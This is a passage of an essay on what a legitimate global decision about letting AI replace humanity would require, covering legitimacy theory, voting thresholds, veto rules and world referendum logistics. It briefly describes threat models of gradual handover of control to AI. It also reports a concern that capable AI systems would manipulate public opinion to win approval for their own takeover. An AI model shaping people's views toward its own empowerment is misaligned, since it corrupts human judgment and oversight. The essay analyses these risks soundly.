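# Institutions proposed for legitimate global decisions about humanity's long-term future

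## What would a decision to let AI replace humanity need in order to be legitimate?

AI succession is the permanent replacement of humanity by AI systems, either because humans die out or because they give up control of their own affairs. Many writers on AI treat it as a catastrophe to prevent, but a few think it need not be one. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most catastrophes that could end humanity would also end civilisation, whereas AI systems that displaced humans could continue civilisation and spread it far beyond Earth. On that view, the long-term future could still hold a great deal of value without humans.

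A succession decision is a collective choice to let AI systems permanently take humanity's place. Anyone who carried out such a replacement would be imposing it on everyone else, and no existing institution has a mandate to make that choice. Candidates for making global decisions include a world referendum, a world parliament, the United Nations General Assembly, unanimous agreement among states, and assemblies of ordinary people drawn by lot.

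### Choosing, refusing and postponing

Humanity could choose succession, refuse it or postpone the decision. Only choosing succession is irreversible, because humans would then either be extinct or have permanently given up the control they would need to act on a change of mind. If people refuse succession, they or their descendants can change their minds later. Postponement also keeps the question open and adds a promise to return to it, perhaps after what some philosophers call a long reflection, an extended period for working out what humanity values before it does anything permanent.

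Refusal and postponement therefore both have option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, relies on this point in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes hard global limits on AI and adds that humanity could still go further later, given strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

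Waiting also does harm, some of it irreversible, such as deaths from diseases that a more capable AI would have cured. Aguirre answers that limited AI tools could deliver such benefits without the more dangerous systems. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, raises the possibility that very powerful AI could help humanity survive other existential threats, in which case a humanity that refused might die of something else and lose the option anyway. These are good reasons to weigh the harm of delay, but refusal still differs from succession because whoever survives the delay can choose again.

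Succession could also happen without anyone deciding on it. *On visions of a good future for humanity* sketches a loss of control that is partial and voluntary at first, then permanent and coercive. In Aguirre's account of how the voluntary part might go, a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers, or a military commander whose enemy does, hands over more and more decisions to avoid losing, until the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead". Together these steps amount to a succession decision, though no single step looks like one and nobody with a right to decide for everyone ever made it. A body with the power to refuse succession would therefore have to use it early, when the question is whether to build or deploy a system, because by the final handover it may be too late.

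### The demand for public authorisation

In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Their text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, says the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". By April 2026, more than 133,000 people had signed it (Rost, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026).

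The Statement does not explain how to establish strong public buy-in. It leaves open whose agreement counts, how large a share must agree, and who would declare the condition met. The vagueness may be deliberate. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets the aim as creating common knowledge that people object to building superintelligence under anything like present conditions, which does not require asking for a particular policy. That is a sensible aim for a petition, but a government deciding whether to lift the ban would need much more detail.

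*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the institute's national US poll, in which 64 percent held that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Aguirre said in the same release that nobody building these systems had been asking humanity if this was OK, and that the institute had. But the poll covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The reported figures do not show that, since a person can dislike the status quo without having a view on racing.

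*Keep the Future Human* requires more than a poll. Aguirre allows that people may eventually want more "sovereign" systems, less like tools and more like wise benefactors. He calls building them a "momentous and irreversible decision" that humanity as a whole should make deliberately, and objects to companies and nations making it by default in a race. Rost cites Aguirre among researchers who hold that building superintelligence without explicit, humanity-wide consent is an impermissible imposition. Aguirre's own wording is looser, because humanity as a whole could decide something, for instance by a vote, while millions of people withheld their consent.

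The Statement and the essay are both about building superintelligence, which amounts to succession only if superintelligence would end human control. Aguirre is sure it would, and compares a person in charge of such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. For someone who expects humans to stay in charge, building superintelligence and letting AI replace humanity are separate decisions, and permission for the first would not cover the second.

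Calls for a public say have continued since. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that a citizens' assembly representative of humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the most advanced AI development. They write that rival companies and states each fear the others will race ahead, so the rivals need a witness they all find credible. In December 2026, Marshall warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

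### Authority, expertise and belief

Legitimacy is an institution's right to decide for others. It matters most for binding decisions, which people or states must follow even if they disagree. A decision to let AI replace humanity would be binding in an extreme sense, since nobody could opt out.

Perceived legitimacy, which political scientists often call sociological legitimacy, is people's belief that an institution has the right to decide. Surveys can measure this belief, but people may hold it about an unjust government and not about a fair institution they have never heard of. It still has practical value, since scholars cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* argue that people comply more readily with rules they helped to make. But it is a less reliable guide when the decision is whether to let AI replace humanity. Aguirre expects highly capable AI systems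 to try to persuade people and shape public narratives, because influence is useful for almost any goal. A large majority might therefore favour replacement only because the systems that stood to gain from it had persuaded people. A legitimate procedure would have to protect people's judgment as well as count their votes.

Expertise doesn't confer authority either. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund's idea of an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that whoever knows best has the right to rule. A doctor may be correct that a patient needs an operation, but the patient still has the right to refuse. Similarly, an AI company or AI system that correctly concluded that succession would produce the best possible future would not thereby gain the right to bring it about. The Statement's two conditions reflect this distinction, since scientists can tell the public whether a system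 is safe but cannot agree to it on the public's behalf.

### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Political philosophers usually ground legitimacy in consent, in fair procedure or in good results, or in some mixture of them.

Consent is the most demanding standard. People who have agreed to something cannot easily complain that others imposed it on them, but consent to succession would require the agreement of every human being, so a single refusal would block it. John Rawls offers a weaker standard. In Rost's summary, he held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons accessible to all of them. This does not require everyone's actual agreement, but it would still be hard for succession to meet. If only an AI system could follow the best argument for handing over the future, citizens could not examine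 the reasons for the decision and would have to take it on trust.

A fair procedure can bind people who voted against the outcome, so it is the obvious basis for legitimacy in a divided world. Thomas Christiano argues that a fair procedure requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise as equal treatment. Jürgen Habermas requires more active participation, with law coming out of real communication among free and equal citizens. But relying on procedure alone is a problem for succession, because people who lose an ordinary election have an extra reason to accept the result, which is that there will be another election, and people who voted against succession and lost would not have that reason.

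Good results might seem to matter most when the stakes are this high, but they are hard to use as a ground for the legitimacy of succession. In Joseph Raz's version of this ground, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already had reason to do. People need not understand how the authority reasons, as long as they can judge its track record for themselves. Succession has no track record because it happens only once, and afterwards humans either do not exist or cannot act on their verdict. People also disagree about what would count as a good result. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, a flourishing AI civilisation could realise the long-term future. Aguirre thinks the future would no longer belong to humans, even in a world where superintelligence might treat them well.

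Another argument for democratic procedures is that they produce better decisions. Landemore has argued in earlier work that diverse groups who deliberate together outperform individual experts, however capable. Rost points out that this argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and that nobody has shown whether it holds against an intelligence unlike any human group.

A harder problem for all of these grounds is that succession, by definition, leaves people no way to revoke or contest AI's power. Democracies routinely hand power to unelected bodies, such as central banks and constitutional courts. According to Rost, this works because the legislature or the voters can watch how the body performs and take the power back. Theories that treat rulers as trustees don't require consent, but they do require that the trust be revocable. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people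 are unfree under any ruler whose power they cannot effectively contest, even a kind one. One could reasonably conclude that no procedure, not even a fair vote, would make AI rule legitimate.

Rost considers the objection that standards from democratic theory will naturally condemn a ruler nobody can understand, so the verdict may be decided in advance. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while algorithms that advise on criminal sentences partly fail the one for legitimacy. This reply is fair, but a defender of succession could still reject the standards themselves, and some people think a community may bind itself forever. Even that defender has to accept that a succession decision would need all of its legitimacy on the day people made it, whereas ordinary institutions can earn part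 of theirs afterwards by answering for what they did.

### Who would be entitled to decide

Before a vote can be held, someone has to decide who may take part. The people entitled to take part in a decision are its demos, and the difficulty of determining who belongs to it is the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve this problem, because people would first need to know who may take part in that vote. The problem is easy to overlook within a country, where everyone takes the existing citizens as given, but the world has no established electorate.

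The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main principles that theorists have proposed for deciding who should have a say. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision, while the all-affected principle gives one to everyone whose interests the decision significantly affects. The two principles can include different people. For example, people in a country outside the World Trade Organization don't have to follow its rules, but the general system of tariffs it regulates still affects them, so only the all-affected principle gives them a say.

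Both principles would give everyone now alive a say in succession, because everyone would be affected and would have to submit to the outcome. No country could opt out and keep its own humans in charge, because then humanity would not have been replaced. People seem to count as "subjected" to the decision even if it leaves no humans to obey anything, because it would be forced on those who wanted to go on living. In this respect, the boundary problem is milder for succession than for tariffs. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that all of humanity shares the risks of superintelligence while the benefits would go mainly to the United States or China. Neither principle would let those two countries settle the matter between themselves, and neither would exclude children, as national electorates do.

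The all-affected principle goes further, because the decision also affects people not yet born. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) cites a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, about 10,000 for each person alive today. If humanity might settle other star systems, or if future minds might be digital, the estimates run from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>. Living people would be a tiny fraction of an electorate that size, and the paper notes that future people cannot take part in politics to defend their interests. The decision would also help determine which of them ever exist, since human extinction would rule out human descendants, while refusing replacement may rule out some of the digital minds in the larger estimates. It remains unsettled whether anyone alive can claim to speak for either group. Both principles do support including all living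 people as a minimum, because they are part of the demos.

### Three tests for an institution

An institution that claimed the right to decide whether AI should replace humanity would have to show that it represents every living person as an equal. Some institutions fall short because they leave people out. Others include everyone, but only through their governments. Only about half of states are democratic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so these institutions represent many people in name only.

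Whether such a procedure is feasible is a separate question, and it depends as much on politics as on logistics. Someone has to set the procedure up, fund it and get powerful states to respect the result. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected every international scheme for governing it. A procedure that American AI companies could ignore with their government's approval would have trouble authorising or forbidding anything.

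The remaining test is whether the institution could legitimately make an irreversible decision. Parliaments and electorates often make mistakes, and people tolerate this largely because they can repeal a law or vote a government out. They would lose that protection if they let AI replace humanity, though higher voting thresholds or repeated votes might make up for some of the loss. Even an institution that represented everyone and ran smoothly could fail this test if its right to decide had always depended on people being able to reverse its decisions.

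## How many people would have to agree?

A world vote on succession would need a threshold, the share of voters who must agree for it to pass. Most referendums use a simple majority, more than half of the votes cast. A supermajority requires a larger share, such as two thirds, and unanimity requires everyone. The threshold matters more for succession than for most questions because a yes would be irreversible.

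### The case for a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must return a result for any set of votes, even if the result is a tie. It must count every voter equally. It must treat the two options alike, so that if every voter switched sides the outcome would switch too. And it must respond to changes of mind, so that a single voter who changes sides can break a tie. A two-thirds requirement doesn't treat the options alike, since 40 percent of voters can block a change that 60 percent support.

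In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule would most often give people their own way if they did not yet know which side they would be on. Michael Taylor proved the same year that the answer is simple majority rule. Under majority rule the satisfied side is never smaller than the disappointed one, whereas under unanimity one objector can disappoint everybody else.

A vote on succession does not fit the assumptions behind either result. May's theorem supports majority rule only if there is reason to treat the two options alike, but one of these is irreversible. Rae's calculation counts an unwanted change and an unwanted refusal as equally bad. It also makes most sense over a long run of votes in which wins and losses average out, but the losers of a vote on succession could not make up for it by winning a later one.

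The German legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius (1987) argues in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie* that majority rule is morally justified because nobody can prove a superior insight into justice, so everyone's conscience must count equally. Ideally people would talk until they all agreed, but since they won't, majority rule comes as close to self-determination for all as is practical. He admits that the losing minority gives up some of its freedom. He adds that a state may ask for that only if people who reject it altogether have the right to leave, but people who rejected a decision on succession would have nowhere to go.

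*Majority Rule* (Novak, 2014), a survey of the research, finds that scholars have neglected the question of why losers put up with majority decisions. One old answer comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that a defeated minority must still see itself as part of the same whole as the majority if it is to accept the result. *The Limits of Legitimation* (Vobruba, 2006) applies this to the European Union, where governments that lose a vote usually speak for a majority at home, so people in those countries may feel that outsiders have overruled them. A world vote on succession could produce the same pattern on a larger scale, with whole countries on the losing side and much less common identity to keep them from leaving. Some federations deal with this problem by requiring a double majority, of voters and of regions.

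### The chance to win later

In 1984 the West German scholars Claus Offe and Bernd Guggenberger published *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy"), a collection of essays. Protesters at the time were defying laws and projects that elected majorities had approved, and Offe's own essay asked whether a majority decision is enough to make a policy legitimate. The argument about reversibility that people associate with the book has five steps:

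1. A majority decision binds people who voted against it, so its authority over them must rest on something other than their agreement.
2. Part of what it rests on is that today's losers may become tomorrow's majority and change the decision.
3. Changing the decision helps them only if they can undo its effects as well as repeal the law.
4. Some decisions have effects that no later majority can undo.
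5. When a majority makes a decision of that kind, it therefore lacks its usual authority over the losers.

Repealing a law does not always undo its effects. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, uses "revisability" for laws and "reversibility" for their consequences. A parliament can vote to close its nuclear power stations, but people must still guard the waste for ten thousand years. Offe wrote that such waste determines how future generations live as if it were a fact of nature, and thought some military and armaments decisions were similar. Andrae also separates effects that nobody can undo from effects that people could undo only at a prohibitive price. Succession belongs to the first kind, and it would remove both the options and the people who could vote on them.

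The claim that losers accept defeat because they might win later is partly about behaviour. Vobruba's hypothesis about perceived legitimacy is that a minority is more likely to accept a decision the more clearly it expects the decision to be reversible. Andrae makes the moral claim that majority rule is legitimate only if a minority that grows into a majority can revise what the old majority decided. Otherwise the principle would apply to only one generation of voters. He quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively".

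But a minority can be bound by a decision for reasons other than the chance to win later. A small religious community may never become a majority, yet most people think it still has to pay its taxes. The courts protect it, it receives a share of public services, and it can win on other issues by joining coalitions. Succession would take those reasons away too, so the argument still holds for succession even if Offe and Guggenberger overemphasize winning the same vote later.

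Succession would also remove the safeguard of being able to leave. Vobruba considers a majority decision legitimate as long as the minority does not break away, but this test is meaningful only if the minority could do so. He calls it subjugation when people submit because they have no way out. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori listed the absence of exit as a feature of every political decision (Sartori, in *Will Democracy Kill Democracy*), though people can usually still emigrate. After a decision in favor of succession, nobody could leave, so the minority's staying would not be evidence that it accepted the decision.

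### Would refusing be any fairer?

Zippelius was answering a broader version of this view, which holds that citizens have agreed to majority rule for normal business but not for questions of existence. He replies that a community most needs a binding procedure for questions of existence, because people will fight a civil war over them. Someone has to decide, and if the majority may not, a minority will, based on its own claim to know better.

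Zippelius is most convincing about choices that people cannot avoid, such as how to keep the peace with a hostile neighbour. Humanity can avoid choosing succession by carrying on as it is. A minority that blocked succession would get its way against the majority, which is a real drawback, but it would not gain the power to govern anyone.

He also argues that a majority may not abolish people's equal standing, because its authority comes from that standing. On his account, everyone must keep an equal right to take part in later decisions, and the German constitution prevents any majority from removing that right. A vote for succession would end it for everybody, including the people who voted yes. So although he is one of the firmest defenders of majority rule on questions of existence, his argument gives a reason to think that no majority could authorise succession.

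Another reply is that refusing can also be irreversible, because more capable AI might have prevented deaths or even extinction. If both options are irreversible, requiring reversibility gives no reason to prefer either, and one might fall back on how many people support each.

This reply shows that the demand can't be absolute. Large political decisions nearly always have some irreversible effects, and Andrae's examples of changes that are too costly to undo include currency reforms and the move from a planned economy to a market. Majorities could hardly govern if they had no authority over any such decisions. But refusing succession only might lead to an irreparable loss, depending on the dangers humanity would face without more powerful AI, while succession removes human choice by definition. Someone who thought extinction nearly certain without succession could reasonably see the two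 as equal, but would then need to persuade others of that forecast.

Offe wanted to amend majority rule rather than abolish it, according to Chaloupek (2004), in a review of Offe's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*. The aim was to bring it closer to the equality it is supposed to provide. He suggested federal procedures, more proportional representation and letting citizens vote on whether a question should go to a vote. Chaloupek finds the last of these vague. Such a preliminary vote would not help much with succession, because a majority large enough to approve succession could presumably also vote to put it on the ballot.

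### Raising the threshold

Vobruba proposes that irreversible steps in European integration require a qualified majority (a supermajority) and that member states have a right to leave. A decision about succession could not include a right to leave, so the supermajority requirement would have to provide the protection that the two safeguards provide together.

The right threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose that having succession forced on you is *k* times as bad as being denied a succession you wanted. If voters' losses are comparable, the benefit to those who vote yes exceeds the harm to those who vote no only when the yes share is more than *k*/(*k* + 1). When the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, which is Rae's answer. If the forced change is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99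 percent. The formula doesn't determine *k*. A person dying of a disease that AI might cure could put it below one, and a value that low would let a minority impose succession on everyone else. The formula also leaves out children and future people, who bear losses without having a vote.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule in advance, who wants to minimise the total of the harm they can expect from decisions that others make against their wishes and the effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the required share of votes rises, and reaches zero at unanimity because nobody can then impose anything on anyone. The effort rises with the required share, slowly at first and then steeply, as the last few people whose votes are needed realise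 that they can hold out for a better deal. Simple majority has no special status on this account, and the same person might want a low threshold for road repairs and a very high one for anything that could ruin them.

People outvoted on succession would lose about as much as anyone can lose, so the best rule is close to unanimity. In ordinary politics a majority can win over objectors with compensation, for instance by paying people who live beside a new motorway, but it could offer people little in exchange for their own replacement and that of their descendants. Vobruba adds that decisions must also be enforced, which is easiest under unanimity because everyone has already agreed, and can be very hard when someone simply gives orders. A narrow vote for succession would leave billions of people with strong reasons to resist it.

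Critics object that Buchanan and Tullock count the harm of unwanted action but not of unwanted inaction. If a change needs 90 percent support, 11 percent of voters can keep everyone else in a situation they want to leave, and people may suffer as much from a law that nobody can change as from a new one. Critics also object that a supermajority rule gives some votes more weight than others, since each no vote cancels two yes votes under a two-thirds rule. Pardo-Álvarez's book *Das Rechtfertigungsdefizit des qualifizierten Mehrheitserfordernisses* defends majority rule in parliaments and argues that supermajority requirements lack a proper justification.

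That complaint is strong against a constitution that protects old privileges, but weaker here because a supermajority rule gives extra weight to the side that leaves the question open. Still, the rule only reduces the number of people who can be overruled. With a 90 percent threshold and eight billion voters, up to 800 million people could vote no and have succession imposed on them.

### If everyone had to agree

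Only unanimity would leave nobody in that position, and the consent standard requires it. Among eight billion people, unanimity is unattainable. If each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, 8,000 people would refuse on average, and the probability that nobody refused would be a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros before any other digit. Even a 50 percent chance of unanimity would require a refusal rate of about one in 11.5 billion, or fewer than one expected refusal worldwide. Some people would refuse on principle, others by mistake or for attention. Infants and people with severe dementia could not give meaningful consent at all.

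Much smaller bodies have failed under the same rule. Zippelius cites the old Polish parliament, in which any member could veto a decision, and the damage this did to the Polish state. A state needs to keep making decisions, so a rule that stops it from acting may destroy it. Humanity has no comparable need to choose succession, and someone could accept paralysis on this one question quite happily. But a person who insists on the consent of every individual is in effect proposing a permanent ban, and should defend it as one. (Unanimity among states is a different proposal, because it involves fewer than 200 parties and each government answers for its whole population.)

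### Letting minorities block what they cannot accept

All the rules so far depend only on the number of supporters, not on how strongly opponents object or whether they object to the same thing. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of collective consent that uses more information. Each voter ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. The rule returns every option to which society consents, which may be all or none, and a later process chooses among them. The paper's examples, such as medical treatments and the behaviour of driverless cars, are more ordinary than succession.

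The simplest rule in the model is an approval threshold, which passes an option if a fixed share of voters finds it acceptable. Dong and colleagues prove that, given a few basic fairness conditions, threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option without regard to the others. The drawback is that 30 percent disapproval counts the same whether it comes from scattered people with mild doubts or from a united group that expects disaster.

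Their disapproval veto core protects the united group. It adapts an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin, that a group should be able to veto a share of the options in proportion to its share of the voters. A group can block an option if two conditions hold:

- every member of the group finds the option unacceptable;
- the share of all the options that every member ranks above it is greater than one minus the group's share of the voters.

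Suppose a ballot has four options: refuse succession permanently, postpone the question, hand over some powers that humans can take back, or choose succession. If 30 percent of voters rank succession last, they all prefer the other three options, which are 75 percent of the ballot. They block succession because 75 percent is more than the share of voters outside the group, which is 70 percent. A group of only 20 percent would fail to block it, because they would need to prefer more than 80 percent of the options.

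If the ballot offers only succession or refusal, the same people prefer one of the two options, or 50 percent. To block succession, they would now have to be more than half of all voters. Under this rule, a yes-or-no ballot therefore gives the minority no more protection than an ordinary majority vote would.

The approval-weighted veto core compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with the whole electorate as in the original. If 30 percent of voters form a group to block succession and the other 70 percent approve of it, the group counts for about 43 percent. This gives small groups slightly more power and large minorities much more. On a yes-or-no ballot, any group larger than a third can block an option, so the variant works like a two-thirds supermajority rule and the minority keeps some protection. The table gives the share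 of voters that must reject an option and rank it last to block it, if everyone else approves of it.

| Options on the ballot | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1/2 | more than 1/3 |
| 3 | more than 1/3 | more than 1/4 |
| 4 | more than 1/4 | more than 1/5 |
| 10 | more than 1/10 | more than 1/11 |

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets, including surveys from nine real elections. In all nine, the disapproval veto core accepted a candidate whom fewer than half the respondents approved of, and the least popular candidate it accepted typically had only 4 percent approval. This rule alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether humanity consents to anything. By contrast, in 37 of 60 exercises about who should receive a donated kidney, a simple 50 percent approval threshold accepted at least one option that a minority could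 have blocked under the veto core. The approval-weighted version guarantees both majority approval and minority protection, and it avoided both problems in all the data.

A decision about succession should probably require more than majority approval. The researchers can raise the threshold by multiplying every group's blocking power. Tripling it ensures that at least two thirds of voters approve of anything that passes, but it also lets a little over 8 percent of voters block the option they rank last of four. The researchers leave open whether a natural rule could combine a two-thirds threshold with more moderate blocking power for small groups. They also assume that voters answer truthfully, although a voter who merely disliked an option would have an obvious reason to mark it unacceptable.

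Whoever writes the ballot would have a lot of power under these rules. Suppose it offers refusal and three versions of succession. Under the veto core, people who reject all three versions can block the one they all like least if they make up more than a quarter of voters. To block the one they all mind least, they must make up more than three quarters, because refusal is the only option they prefer to it. An organiser who wanted succession could stop a large minority from blocking it by adding more versions to the ballot.

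The rules also treat every option alike, as May's theorem does, so supporters of succession can block refusal in the same way. This might work out well on the original four-option ballot. If 30 percent reject succession and rank it last, and another 30 percent do the same to permanent refusal, both drop out, leaving postponement and the handover that humans can take back, unless other groups block those too. A yes-or-no ballot has no compromise option. If 60 percent approve only of succession and 40 percent approve only of refusal, the approval-weighted version blocks both. Humanity would then presumably carry on as before, as the 40 percent wanted.

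## Could the whole world vote in a referendum?

In a world referendum, every adult on Earth would vote directly on the same question, and every vote would count equally. Nobody has ever held one. The idea dates back to at least 1908, when the Swedish pacifist Klas Pontus Arnoldson promoted a global referendum to abolish national armies and set up a joint police force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Panel explores a global referendum* (2021).

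Some supporters think a referendum would suit the world better than an election. *Could California Enact Global Policy—by Ballot Initiative?* (Fox and Hounds Daily, 2019) argues that political parties and candidates rarely mean much outside their own countries, whereas a ballot measure has no nationality and organisers can translate it into any language. This is a fair point, but it depends heavily on how the measure is worded.

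### Who has proposed a world vote

Vote World Parliament, a small North American campaign, tried to hold a global referendum online to win a mandate for a directly elected world parliament. Its undated press release, *Website voting booths in 53 languages for global referendum on world democracy*, describes a yes-or-no ballot that anyone with a website could host. The campaign wanted at least two billion votes and suggested that the result might be binding under international law if two thirds of them were yes. Board member Raj Shekhar Chandola claimed in the campaign's newsletter, *January 2013, Issue #39 of The WorldVoter* (2013), that two billion votes would have legal force even if no national government supported the result.

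States make international law through treaties and settled practice, so a private group's vote count does not create it. The target is also lower than it sounds, since two thirds of two billion is 1.33 billion people, less than a quarter of the world's adults today. The campaign never came close. It had about 21,500 votes before the website booths opened and 22,165 in January 2013, or one for every 90,000 it needed. By February 2011 it had already opened a "second front", lobbying town councils for resolutions in favour of a referendum.

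Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia, proposed a world referendum on climate change at the UN's Copenhagen summit in December 2009. The blog post *Questions for the Referendum on Climate Change* reproduced his five questions. The following April, about 35,000 people met in Cochabamba, Bolivia, for the Peoples World Conference on Climate Change and the Rights of Mother Earth. Their final agreement, which Bolivia sent to the UN, called for a global vote so that the leaders of a few rich countries would not decide for everyone. *The Experience of the First World People's Conference on Climate Change* (2011), Bolivia's slides for UN climate negotiators, argued that people affected by climate change should have a voice, which is close to the all-affected principle.

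The global referendum was planned for April 2011 (Chávez 2010, *Wanted*). The organisers would invite governments to hold the vote and ask campaign groups to hold it wherever governments refused (Mackinnon 2010, *A global referendum on militarisation and climate change*). National and regional committees could also change the questions to suit local concerns, which would have made the world result meaningless because voters in different countries might have answered different questions. Jim Shultz of the Democracy Center complained that the working group apparently argued more about a question on abolishing capitalism than about how to run a global referendum (Common Dreams 2010, *A New Climate Movement in Bolivia*). No world vote took place on the planned date.

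Global Challenges Foundation's *Global vote* (2018), a two-sentence entry in a library of ideas, proposes that the UN organise referendums on issues such as the Paris climate agreement. In February 2021 the World Academy of Art and Science held a panel on global referendums, where Andreas Bummel of Democracy Without Borders asked whether such a vote should express world opinion symbolically or make world law. The panel did not settle the question, and Bummel preferred to begin with smaller steps, including a citizens' initiative at the UN and a home-made voting platform. World Parliament Experiment and Democracy Without Borders' *A Global Voting Platform (GVP)* (2020) describes such a platform in beta testing, with identity checks yet to be added.

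Calls for a referendum on AI are vague. In February 2026 the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley argued in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* that the public has a legitimate claim to govern any system that shapes billions of lives, and that "we need to put it to the vote", though he said he had no idea what the question on the ballot would be. An online petition, *We Did Not Consent*, calls for "referendum-style processes" alongside a global oversight council. Another, *End Wars and Hunger Now*, proposes a permanent platform where every adult, once verified by email or phone, could vote on questions including AI rules. This would not ensure one vote per person, because one person can have many email addresses and several phones.

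| Proposal | Who would run it | Who could take part | Would the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote World Parliament | The campaign, through volunteers' websites | Adults with internet access | The campaign thought so, above two billion votes |
| Morales and the Cochabamba conference | Willing governments, otherwise campaign groups | Everyone, through local committees | No legal mechanism |
| Global Challenges Foundation | The UN | Unspecified | Unspecified |
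| World Academy panel | Civil society groups, on a shared platform | As many people as possible | Speakers left it open |
| Sidley's column | Unspecified | The public | Unspecified |

None of these proposals gives a world majority the legal power to bind anyone, and none was designed for an irreversible decision.

### From the voter roll to the count

India's 2024 general election is the best evidence that a very large vote can work. Nearly 980 million people registered and 646.4 million voted, in seven phases and at more than 1.05 million polling stations, according to the Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025). The election used 15 million polling and security staff, almost 400,000 vehicles, 135 special trains and 1,692 flights (The Pioneer's *India created world record with 64.2 cr people voting in LS polls* (2024)). The world has about 5.8 billion adults, six times India's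 electorate, so at Indian ratios a world referendum would need about 6.2 million polling stations and 89 million staff. Those numbers are enormous but not unreasonable, since most countries already have people and buildings for elections.

India also had one election commission, one law and one voter roll, while no global voter roll exists. Organisers would have to merge national registers, remove duplicate entries for people with two passports, and add refugees, stateless people and people in countries that hold no national elections. Governments control most of the records, so a government that disliked the referendum could withhold them.

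Many people could not prove who they are. More than 800 million lack official proof of identity, over half of them children, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. That leaves up to 400 million adults, and some groups are affected more than others. Only about 80 percent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have identity papers, and in Niger men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have them. A strict identity rule would therefore exclude African women far more often than European men. Officials can relax the rule by letting neighbours vouch for voters and by marking fingers with ink to stop people voting twice, but this allows some fraud.

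Online voting would not need the trains and polling stations, but it would exclude many more people. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts 1.8 billion adults without access to a digital identity that works online. In Vietnam, 70 percent of adults own a digital ID, but fewer than 20 percent have ever used it. Voting by phone also lacks the privacy of a polling booth, so a husband, employer or party official could watch someone vote.

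Language is a smaller obstacle. Vote World Parliament relied on Google Translate for its 53 versions, but an irreversible decision would need better translations, because speakers of several thousand languages would have to understand the question in the same way. Human translators could translate it in different directions and compare the results, but a word such as "control" may have no exact equivalent in some languages.

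Counting the votes creates a conflict between openness and safety. If each polling station publishes its own result, anyone can add up the results and detect a false total, but a hostile government can see how each village voted. Organisers can protect the villages by mixing ballots from many places before counting them, but then everyone has to trust the people who do the mixing.

Observers could deter some of the cheating. Putting two observers at a random one percent of 6.2 million stations would take about 124,000 people, all of whom would need permission to enter the host country and move around. Even a well-run election has some fraud. In India, 9,634 people received a special ballot because someone else appeared to have voted in their name already, according to Deccan Herald's *Unprecedented compared to other democracies EC shares data on Lok Sabha polls* (2024). That is one in 67,000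 votes, not counting cases where the real voter stayed at home. Fraud on that scale would not change a world result, but a government that invented votes could change it.

Paying for a world referendum would probably be the easiest part. Elections in settled democracies tend to cost one to three dollars per registered voter, which would put a world vote at roughly $6 billion to $17 billion. In Cambodia in 1993, where the UN had to build an electoral system from nothing, the cost was about $45 per voter. At that rate a world vote would cost $260 billion, which is still small for a decision about whether humanity continues.

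### How many adults could vote freely?

People can vote freely only if they can cast a secret ballot, hear both sides, campaign for either and expect an honest count. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, has thousands of country experts rate how far each country meets such conditions. It counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies (Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*). About 2.3 billion people live in closed autocracies such as China, and 3.8 billion in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall well short of fair. The other 2.2 billion live in democracies.

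A rough estimate of the adults who could vote freely needs three assumptions:

- Adults are 70 percent of the population in every type of country. (Rich democracies are older, so this slightly undercounts their voters.)
- People can vote freely if V-Dem classes their country as a democracy.
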